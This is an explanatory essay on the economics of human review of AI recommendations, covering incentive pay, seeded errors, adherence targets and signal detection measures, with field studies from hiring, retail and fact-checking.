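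How much hurried ratings damage the training data depends on what raters do when they run out of time. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If a timer makes them guess at random on 40% of the tasks, they will pick the better answer 68% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%). Raters still pick the better answer more often than not, so the developer can make up for the guessing by collecting more ratings. This is expensive, because it takes nearly three times as many ratings to be equally sure which answer is better.

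Shortcuts are worse than random guesses because they can consistently push raters toward the wrong answer. Suppose one answer is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but long, confident and neatly formatted. If the timer leads raters to pick the more polished answer in 60% of cases, and they judge the other 40% with their usual 80% accuracy, the correct answer will win only 32% of the time. The model would then learn to favor the polished wrong answer, and more ratings of the same kind would strengthen that preference.

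The raters work at the same speed in both examples, so the developer couldn't use records of time per task to distinguish them. The developer could instead give a sample of the same answers to raters without a timer and check whether the timed raters' mistakes tend to favour one kind of answer.

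## Why is careful checking harder to pay for as the AI improves?

The contractors who set timers for raters could see how fast the raters worked but not how carefully they read. In the standard economic account, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a strong reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Factory workers paid per item may make more items of worse quality, and critics of test-based pay for teachers fear that teachers will neglect whatever the tests leave out. Strongly rewarding reviewers for speed would likewise draw effort away from careful checking, which is not measured.

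### How large should a bonus for speed be?

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, apart from an adjustment for risk, the best bonus for finishing one more case equals the value of finishing it minus the value of the care it displaces.

If a lender gains $3 from each extra application a reviewer clears, and the reviewer makes time for it by skipping checks worth $2, the bonus for each extra application should be $1. If the skipped checks are worth $4, the same subtraction gives minus $1, so the lender should charge reviewers for working faster. Reviewers could avoid the charge by working slowly, so in practice the best bonus may be zero.

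The paper also considers an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed.

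An extra cent per case wouldn't make real reviewers stop reading files, but a large enough bonus could make them almost stop. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lender could do this by sending simple and complicated applications to different reviewers, but it can't separate speed from care within a single application.

### Why paying for correct decisions gets expensive

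A firm can instead pay for correct decisions, at least where it can find out which ones were correct. This works well with a poor AI system but badly with a good one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises it.

As before, *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1 and catches an error with probability *e*. The burden of this effort on the reviewer is *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care is more tiring than the last. The final decision is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so it is correct with probability 1 − *p* + *pe*.

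If the firm pays *R* for each correct decision, the reviewer expects to gain *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2. More effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors, the firm has to set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

The table treats these units as dollars and assumes that each uncaught error costs the firm $10,000.

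| AI error rate | Pay per correct decision | Expected pay per case | Expected pay with no effort | Loss prevented per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $500 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 | $5 |

In every row, effort costs the reviewer 12.5 cents and adds 25 cents to expected pay. The rest of the pay is for decisions that the AI got right by itself. In the last row, 12.5 cents' worth of effort would save the firm $5, but the firm would have to pay almost $500 to get that effort.

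In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find the same mechanism in a model of investment firms and call it a free-riding effect. When a firm pays workers for success, better AI makes success more likely even if they shirk, so the firm has to offer them more to make effort worthwhile.

Reviewers may also accept the AI's answer when they know they could do better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the choice between accepting that answer and solving the problem alone. Suppose a person working alone would be right 97% of the time, would spend effort worth 30 cents, and would gain $10 by being right instead of wrong. That person should accept the answer of an AI that is right 95% of the time, because the extra two percentage points of accuracy are worth 20 cents, less than the effort.

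Fining reviewers $500 for each missed error would give them the same incentive as the last row of the table at a much lower cost to the firm. But a reviewer who handled 100 cases a day with the intended effort would still owe $500 about once every 20 working days, for a mistake the AI made. Such fines aren't possible in the models, where pay can't fall below zero.

### Can a cleverer pay rule avoid the problem?

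In the first of two theorems, Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer is indifferent to risk and works under a linear scheme, in which pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions. They prove that expected pay must be at least *C*/*p* to keep effort above a given level, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. Random spot checks don't lower expected pay, because a firm that checks one decision in 20 has to pay 20 times as much for each correct decision it checks.

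The second theorem covers any rule based only on which final decisions were correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, expected pay must be at least *C* × log(1/*p*), with a different constant. This minimum also grows without limit as the AI improves, but far more slowly. When the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold while log(1/*p*) only triples. The actual cost may be higher than the minimum.

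Both theorems assume that reviewers know the AI's error rate and the pay rule, that they dislike effort from the first minute, and that pay is never negative. The second also assumes that getting more decisions right never reduces a reviewer's pay, and its proof requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate.

A firm that knows its AI's error rate can sometimes pay less than the second theorem suggests. With an error rate of 0.1%, it could offer $824 for each batch of 1,000 decisions that contains no errors. The reviewer would then do best by choosing an effort of 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of the bonus, against 37% with no effort. The expected cost is about 50 cents per case instead of almost $500. But the firm would have to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right, which could cost more than the review. A reviewer who made the intended effort would also miss the whole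 bonus 39% of the time.

The theorems don't cover a bounty for each real error a reviewer corrects, because that bounty depends on the AI's original answer as well as the final one. At an error rate of 0.1%, a $500 bounty would produce an effort of 0.5 at an expected cost of 25 cents per case, and the firm would have to verify only the overrides. But a reviewer with 100 cases a day would earn the bounty about once every 20 working days, and a lender might not know for years whether it owed the money.

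### Paying reviewers to catch seeded errors

Seeded errors remove the wait for the right answer, because the firm already knows it. Yin and colleagues propose planting them in a random share *r* of cases and paying a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. Extra effort then raises expected pay at the rate *r* × *b*, so the reviewer chooses effort *e* = *rb*. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a better AI doesn't weaken the incentive.

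When 5% of cases contain seeded errors and catching one earns a $10 bonus, the reviewer's effort is 0.5, meaning they catch half of the seeded errors. Their expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per case. A reviewer who accepts everything earns no bonus. Reviewers who can't tell which cases are seeded have to check every case equally hard, so they also catch half of the AI's real errors.

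The scheme needs a safeguard when reviewers can only accept or reject recommendations. Yin and colleagues apply it to data labelling, where the reviewer has to supply the correct label to earn the bonus. Without that requirement, a reviewer could reject everything, catch every seeded error and collect 50 cents per case without reading anything. The firm would have to require the right correction, or withhold bonuses from reviewers who also reject recommendations it knows to be correct.

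Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors. If they can do this before reading a case closely, they will work on the seeded cases and accept the rest unread. If they can only guess roughly, the incentive is weaker but remains. A reviewer who thinks an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being seeded, instead of 5%, will review it with an effort of 0.4.

How easily reviewers recognise the planted errors depends on how the firm makes them. One easy way to make many is to alter the AI's output, but this may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Numerical recommendations are especially hard to alter well, because a careful reviewer might reasonably accept a loan amount changed by 1%, while anyone would notice one multiplied by ten.

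Planted errors look natural when they are mistakes the AI made in the past, but the firm needs a collection of these, and it can collect only mistakes that somebody noticed. A newer version of the AI may also make different kinds of mistakes.

Seeded errors also cost money to make and check. If each one costs $20, seeding 5% of cases adds $1 per case, four times the expected bonus. If the firm instead seeded 1% of cases and raised the bonus to $50, effort and the expected bonus would stay the same, and the seeding cost would fall to 20 cents per case. But a reviewer with 100 cases a day would see about one seeded error instead of five, and a reviewer who dislikes risk would find the rarer, larger bonus less attractive.

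Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations using data from an election survey and a protein study. Compared with other methods, it cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. It kept an advantage on the survey data even when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the firm expected. An equation set these reviewers' effort, so the results can't show how people would respond to the bonus. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command doesn't show this either, because it measured attention in testers who had no reason to expect a reward for catching one.

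### When a firm might prefer a worse AI system

If a firm can only pay for correct decisions, a more accurate AI can leave it worse off. Take the firm that loses $10,000 for every uncaught error, and let it choose the cheapest level of effort:

- With a 10% error rate, it pays $10 per correct decision. The reviewer makes full effort and catches everything, so each case costs the firm $10.
- With a 1% error rate, full effort costs $100 per case in pay, and no effort costs $100 per case in errors. Anything in between also costs about $100.
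- With a 0.1% error rate, the firm does best to drop the review and accept an average loss of $10 per case.

The firm would rather have an AI that is wrong 10% of the time than one that is wrong 1% of the time. This preference would disappear if the firm could seed errors, which means deliberately planting them for reviewers to find. If it seeded errors in 5% of cases and paid reviewers a $20 bonus for each one they caught, it would get full effort for $1 per case, plus the cost of making the errors, whatever the AI's error rate.

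According to a partly AI-generated summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon argue that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already found, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that an employer who needs human effort may invest less in making its AI reliable.

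Colliard and Zhao reach a different conclusion for the investment firms in their model, which always gain from a better machine. One difference is that their workers and machines do separate tasks, whereas a reviewer checks the machine's output. Even in their model, a better machine can reduce total welfare, because some firms stop using workers whose output was still worth more than the effort it took.

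A firm may also keep the better AI and stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work always produces $100 and costs the worker $10 in effort, while passable work produces $100 only 80% of the time and costs $6 in effort. Careful work takes an extra $4 of effort and raises the worker's chance of being paid for success by 20 percentage points, so the firm has to pay $20 for success to make the extra effort worthwhile. The firm then earns $80 from careful work, more than the $74 it would earn on average from passable work at a wage of $6.

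If AI then cuts the effort cost of careful work to $9 and that of passable work to $3, the gap widens to $6 and the pay for success has to rise to $30. Careful work now earns the firm $70, while passable work at a wage of $3 earns it $77. The firm switches to passable work and makes less than it did before the AI. A firm that foresaw this could refuse to adopt the AI, but Fahn and colleagues point out that workers may use it anyway.

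#### Predictable weak spots

An AI is much cheaper to supervise if reviewers can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 1% of cases. If the errors could be anywhere, catching half of them costs $49.75 per case under the simple pay rule. If they all fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 10%, and the firm can pay $4.75 for each of those cases and leave the rest unchecked. That averages 47.5 cents per case across all cases.

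The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output. The saving from checking only the tenth of cases where the AI is weak depends on the weak spots staying there. If an update moves some of the errors into the other nine-tenths, nobody will be looking for them.

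### Do professional norms fill the gap?

In most of these models, reviewers care only about pay and effort. But many professionals would be ashamed to sign a file they hadn't read. Whether that shame keeps them reviewing as the AI improves depends on what they care about.

A reviewer might care about outcomes and feel as bad about each missed error as about losing $50. Without any bonus, this reviewer's effort would be 50 × *p*, which is 0.5 when the AI's error rate, *p*, is 1% and 0.05 when it is 0.1%. As the AI improves, concern about harm motivates less effort, just as a bonus for correct decisions does, because each check is less likely to prevent harm.

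Another reviewer might read every file because the job requires it. They get the same satisfaction from a check whether or not it finds an error, so this motive doesn't weaken as the AI improves. The motive resembles the willingness to work without a bonus that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, and a reward for speed can undermine it.

Reviewers' effort also depends on the error rate they think the AI has. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misperceptions of an AI's capability shape their effort. In the simple model, reviewers who underestimate an improved AI will keep checking it carefully, while those who are impressed by a fluent but weak AI will check too little.

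People also differ in how conscientious they are, and a better AI can change who does the reviewing. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, in which researchers can decline an invitation to assess a paper. In the model, once AI can write a passable review, less conscientious researchers who would otherwise have declined start accepting invitations and letting the AI do the work. The journal gets more reviewers, but their average effort falls.

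The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative infers from a model that "professional norms alone are not enough" to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the evidence on professionals is mixed. The most direct test is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The recruiters judged applicants only on mathematical ability, for which he had objective scores, and were rewarded for choosing well. He randomly gave them AI recommendations of different quality, or none, and told them which kind to expect.

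Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and were less accurate than those with the weaker AI. They were also more likely to select the candidate it recommended. Neither professional habits nor performance rewards kept their effort up. The result came mainly from experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their independence made them less accurate when the AI was perfect, because any change they made was a mistake.

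Wharton Human AI Research describes a study of several hundred radiologists in which an AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them. Yet those who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. Those who saw them gave them some weight, but too little relative to their own judgement. If they had simply wanted to save effort, they could have copied the tool's answers, and most of them would have scored higher.

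People can also put in less effort without deferring more to the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants tried less hard when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. A reviewer like this may skim a file, trust a first impression and override a correct recommendation.

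## When is it right to push reviewers to follow the system?

Some reviewers add more errors than they correct. If a system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, a reviewer who corrects 4 of those errors but also overrides 8 correct recommendations leaves 9 errors in the final decisions, compared with 5 if the reviewer had accepted every recommendation. Pressing this reviewer to agree more often would probably help.

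Several field studies in hiring and retail have examined how good people's overrides are. None tested an adherence target, but they give some idea of what an organization could gain or lose by setting one.

### Are overrides usually right?

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that gave managers the results of an online test taken by applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study followed the 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the firms introduced the test.

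The test was useful. Locations adopted it at different times, and people hired with its help stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the median worker leaves after 99 days, and the first few weeks of that are paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager might make an exception because they knew something the test had missed, or because of a bias or mistake, such as favouring people with similar interests or trusting an interview too much. Exceptions should lead to better hires if they reflect good information and worse hires if they reflect bias or mistakes, so the researchers compared managers at the same location who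 had similar applicants but made different numbers of exceptions.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), their hires' tenure was 6 to 7% shorter. Firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign that these managers were choosing people who would work harder for a shorter time.

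The managers didn't make exceptions at random, and the data didn't include job offers, so some yellow applicants may have got the job only because a green one turned it down. A more direct comparison used applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Even this comparison may make the test look better than it is, since managers probably went back for the best of the people they had passed over.

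A randomised trial at a US car-parts retailer provided stronger evidence. The retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with the retailer to test whether the buyers had useful information that the tool lacked. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Kesavan and Kushwaha reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

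This fits older advice on forecasting. *Against Your Better Judgment?* drew on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, and concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited people's adjustments to statistical forecasts.

### Products the system knew little about

The buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts new to the market. The overall result was still negative because most car parts are older, and the tool did better on those.

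The tool had no sales history for a new part, but George Mason University reports that buyers often talk to the original manufacturers. These manufacturers see early which parts fail, because owners of cars under warranty get replacement parts through dealers, who order from them. A rule that forced buyers to follow the tool in every case would have kept them from using this information.

Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another experiment with Dayton Steele at a spare-parts chain. This time, merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out how to stock the stores. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that their changes raised profits by 4.92% compared with automation alone. Merchants may have done better in this experiment because they supplied information and left the calculation to the algorithm, but the two experiments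 also differed in other ways.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele explain in the web appendix to their paper when adjustments help. If the algorithm's forecast error is ε and the merchant's adjustment is η, the variance of the final error is var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η). Adjustments add noise, var(η), so they improve the forecasts only if merchants tend to adjust down when the algorithm's forecast is too high and up when it is too low, which makes the last term negative. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130, so the forecasts improved.

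The improvement was very uneven. The mean squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones, even though merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of the established products. The highest-earning fifth of products accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit, and adjustments to some low-margin products lost money. This chain could have kept nearly all the benefit by letting merchants adjust only its most profitable products.

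*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers' changes improved the forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and worsened them when the managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

### How Zara raised adherence without a target

An organisation that wants fewer bad overrides can also try to find out why people make them. The fashion chain Zara built a system to recommend clearance prices, and a 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers who set each country's prices could override it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in winter 2010 managers followed the system's recommendations 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

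The managers cut prices too eagerly. The median price cut the system recommended in a given week was zero, but the median cut the managers made was 20%. Before the system was introduced, they had aimed to sell everything by the end of the sales, and they apparently still had that aim. But selling out can bring in less revenue than holding the price and having some stock left over. The managers were more likely to override the system the longer a product would take to sell out.

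Zara managers' pay already rose with revenue, but this alone hadn't solved the problem of low adherence to the system's recommendations. In 2011, Zara began showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012, it also showed them their own figure from the same week a year earlier. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

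Zara didn't randomise these changes, and the comparison group had helped request them. Adherence rose most (15 points) among the managers who had followed the system least, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that would have happened anyway, because unusually low or high rates in one season tend to move back towards the average. Still, Zara seems to have gained much of what an adherence target would aim for without making anyone afraid to disagree. Revenue also improved over the period, though it is unclear how much of this came from higher adherence.

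### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

An organisation can use a system's reported confidence to choose which cases the system decides and which go to people. Agarwal and colleagues worked out where to make that split in their fact-checking experiment. About 1,500 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw an AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers had calibrated them, so about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

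The only data the method requires from participants is how often they are right at each level of the AI's estimate, *x*, which the researchers call V(*x*). The AI's own accuracy can be calculated from the estimate. If *x* is 81%, answering "true" will be right 81% of the time, and if *x* is 24%, answering "false" will be right 76% of the time, so the AI's accuracy is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Each case should go to the participants or the AI, whichever is more accurate at that value of *x*.

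| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI's answer | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have scored higher by copying it. They were overconfident, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also put in less effort when the AI was certain, and took about 40% less time on a statement than when its estimate was 50%.

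V(*x*) also shows whether people should see the estimate in the cases they decide. If they don't, they have to treat each case as if it had the group's average estimate. The curve bends upwards, so people do at least as well on average when they see each estimate. But the curve is nearly flat between 33% and 69%, so the estimates add very little in that range.

A second round with about 2,000 new participants tested these predictions.

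| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest added almost nothing. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, not on how the organisation chose which cases to show them. That isn't quite true, but all the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the method's predictions.

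A rule that people must always follow the AI would have produced the result in the third row, which is about as good as the 73.5% that people scored in the first round when they decided with its help. The rule looks better with a stronger AI. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with web search. The model was right 86.4% of the time by itself, while people who saw its estimates and made every decision would score 83.0%. The best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people and beat the AI alone by less than half a percentage point.

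These figures for the newer model assume that people respond to an estimate as they did in 2024. The participants were also amateurs checking facts that anyone could look up. A car-parts buyer who has just spoken to a manufacturer might be more accurate than a confident system, in which case V(*x*) would be above the AI's accuracy where these participants fell below it. Professionals may also make mistakes for different reasons. Some of the same researchers had found that radiologists, who also underused an AI's advice, weren't overconfident about their own judgement.

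### When is an adherence target defensible?

An adherence target makes the most sense when reviewers override too often but some of their overrides are worth keeping. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Frankel in which, under some conditions, a firm does best by limiting how many exceptions each manager can make, which is similar to setting an adherence target.

The organisation has to know how accurate the system is on the kind of case the target covers. The car-parts retailer's tool was good for old products and poor for new ones, so a single accuracy figure would have seemed to justify a target for new products too.

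An organization that pushes reviewers to follow the system also needs evidence that overrides do more harm than good in the cases where it applies that pressure. Showing that most overrides are wrong isn't enough, because a wrong override and a wrongly accepted recommendation may not be equally harmful. If ending a patient's care too early is nine times as bad as paying for a few unnecessary days, a reviewer should override a recommendation to stop paying whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 10%. An adherence target that discouraged those overrides would do harm even if most of them turned out to be wrong.

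Errors should be quick to detect and reversible, because a target will cause some wrong acceptances even if it improves decisions on average. Clearance pricing fits these conditions well. Zara's managers could see sales every week, and if they followed a recommendation to leave a price alone, they could still cut it later. Company rules didn't let them raise a price once they had cut it. Hiring fits less well, because a firm soon learns that a new employee has left but never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

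Reviewers also need to be able to make exceptions without hurting their ratings, at least when they can point to information the system didn't have. Otherwise they may give up their most valuable overrides first, because these are often the hardest to justify, much as hurried patent examiners made fewer of their most demanding rejections. Reviewers could abuse this freedom, so someone would have to check how a sample of the exceptions turned out. The naviHealth target doesn't meet this condition, since former employees said they could be punished for extra days that Medicare's rules justified, and a patient sent home too early can't easily get the lost care back.

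The car-parts experiment suggests how to get the evidence to defend a target. An organisation can record its reviewers' overrides, apply a random half of them and compare the results with those of the cases where it kept the system's recommendation. This is reasonable for stocking shelves but not for decisions where ignoring a correct objection could seriously hurt someone. In those cases, the organisation will usually lack the evidence to defend a target.

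### Would it be more honest to automate?

If overrides make things worse on every kind of case the organisation can identify, the evidence for setting a target also supports removing the review. A reviewer who must agree 99% of the time adds cost and delay, and lets customers believe that a person is making the decision. Letting the system decide such cases by itself, and saying so, would be more honest and would free people for the cases where they help. In the fact-checking experiment, automating the cases where the system had high confidence cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

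The best reason to keep a reviewer is that a system can be confident and wrong about something new. Its confidence is calibrated on past cases, and a faulty data feed or a change in the market could make it wrong about thousands of cases at once. A reviewer who reads the files might notice, but one under a strict adherence target has little reason to look and would be penalised for acting on what they saw. The risk of such errors therefore justifies keeping reviewers only if their review is more than nominal.

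Open automation also assigns responsibility more sensibly. The person who chooses the confidence level at which the system decides alone can see the error rates and change the cut-off. A reviewer with a quota can do neither, but would still be recorded as the decision-maker.

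## How can an organisation tell real review from rubber-stamping?

An organisation that keeps its reviewers should check that they are assessing the recommendations. A reviewer who does so should accept wrong recommendations less often than right ones. The overall acceptance rate can't show this difference because it combines the two.

Suppose two reviewers each handle the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and overrides 30 of the wrong ones and 19 right ones. Reviewer B has heard that managers distrust people who never object, so overrides 49 recommendations picked at random. The last column of the table shows what happens if the system decides alone.

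| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | 30 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | 19 | 46 or 47 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 95.1% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 39 | about 94 | 50 |

The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a person to a decision process doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Reviewer B makes outcomes much worse, yet has the same acceptance rate as Reviewer A. A rule that everyone must override at least 3% of recommendations may not prevent this, because the easiest way to obey it is to do what Reviewer B does.

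### Sensitivity and criterion

The acceptance rate depends on both how well reviewers can tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones and how readily they object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study people who oversee AI. They also apply it to unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the reviewer should have caught.

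Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct recommendations look odd. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the catch rate and the false override rate are enough to calculate both:

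- sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)
- criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2%) is −2.05. Reviewer A's catch rate of 60% and false override rate of 2% give a sensitivity of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.9. Reviewer B overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so B's sensitivity is zero.

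Now suppose the company introduces an adherence target, and A's catch rate falls to 30% and the false override rate to 0.3%. Sensitivity is almost unchanged at 2.2, but the criterion has risen to 1.6. A can still tell right from wrong about as well as before, but has to be much more suspicious before objecting. The same model gives the threshold in the terms used earlier. A used to override when the chance of an error was above about 30%, and now waits until it is above about 67%. (The odds of an error at the criterion are *e* raised to the power of sensitivity × criterion, divided by 19, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.)

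This pattern points to incentives more than to lost skill. Of A's 49 original overrides, 30 were correct (61%), compared with 15 of the 18 that remain under the target (83%). Somebody who had lost the ability to spot errors couldn't have become so selective. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the criterion as depending on the positive or negative value a person gives each outcome, and a target changes those values.

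Other causes leave different traces:

| What happens to Reviewer A | Catch rate | False override rate | Acceptance rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 2% | 95.1% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Overrides only when surer | 30% | 0.3% | 98.2% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Accepts half the cases unread | 30% | 1% | 97.6% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Gets tired and sees errors less clearly | 40% | 6% | 92.3% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

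A tired reviewer who is still just as willing to object will object to more correct recommendations, so the acceptance rate may even fall. Fatigue should also increase with time on shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of airport baggage screeners under a high workload, whose detection rate began to drop after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that time.

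Skipping cases lowers measured sensitivity even though A reads the remaining files as well as before, so a drop in sensitivity doesn't rule out the target as the cause. A tight speed target could produce this pattern, or one close to the tired reviewer's, since a hurried reviewer has less evidence. Poor tools can lower sensitivity too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the obstacles to oversight, but they also ask whether overseers have the right information, can notice it and know how to interpret it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. In the first, how well they spotted errors depended on the information they got before the task, and in the second, on the design of the information they saw during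 it.

A criterion may also rise legitimately, because errors have become rarer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion, which depends on the ratio of right recommendations to wrong ones and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, A's best criterion is 1.3 when the system is wrong 5% of the time and 2.0 when it is wrong 1% of the time. An organisation that introduces a target just as its vendor ships a better model will struggle to tell the two effects apart.

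By the same formula, whether a higher criterion is harmful depends on how bad each type of error is. A's final decisions contained 39 errors before the target and would contain 38 after it. But if letting an error through is ten times as bad as overriding a correct recommendation, the total harm rises from 219 units to 353.

### Time per case

Most review software already records how long each case was open, so time is the easiest evidence to collect. Very short times can show that no review took place, because nobody can assess a medical claim in the fraction of a second that the former Cigna doctor described.

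Average review times can hide rubber-stamping. A reviewer who averages two minutes might spend two minutes on every file, or nearly four minutes on half of them and a few seconds on the rest. A plot of all the times would show one peak in the first case and two in the second. Comparing review times with file lengths also helps, because someone who is reading will normally take longer over thirty pages than over three.

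Short review times don't prove rubber-stamping. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for people checking whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against a defendant who hadn't responded. People who used the tool finished the various checks 24% to 34% faster and were also more accurate. A minimum review time based on the old process could have wrongly flagged these reviewers as rubber-stamping.

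What reviewers look at may be a better sign of real review than how long they take. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in financial briefs and limited how many times an AI reviewer could look up a line in the original accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The percentages may differ for people, but a human reviewer who never opens an applicant's bank statements can't find an error that only the statements reveal.

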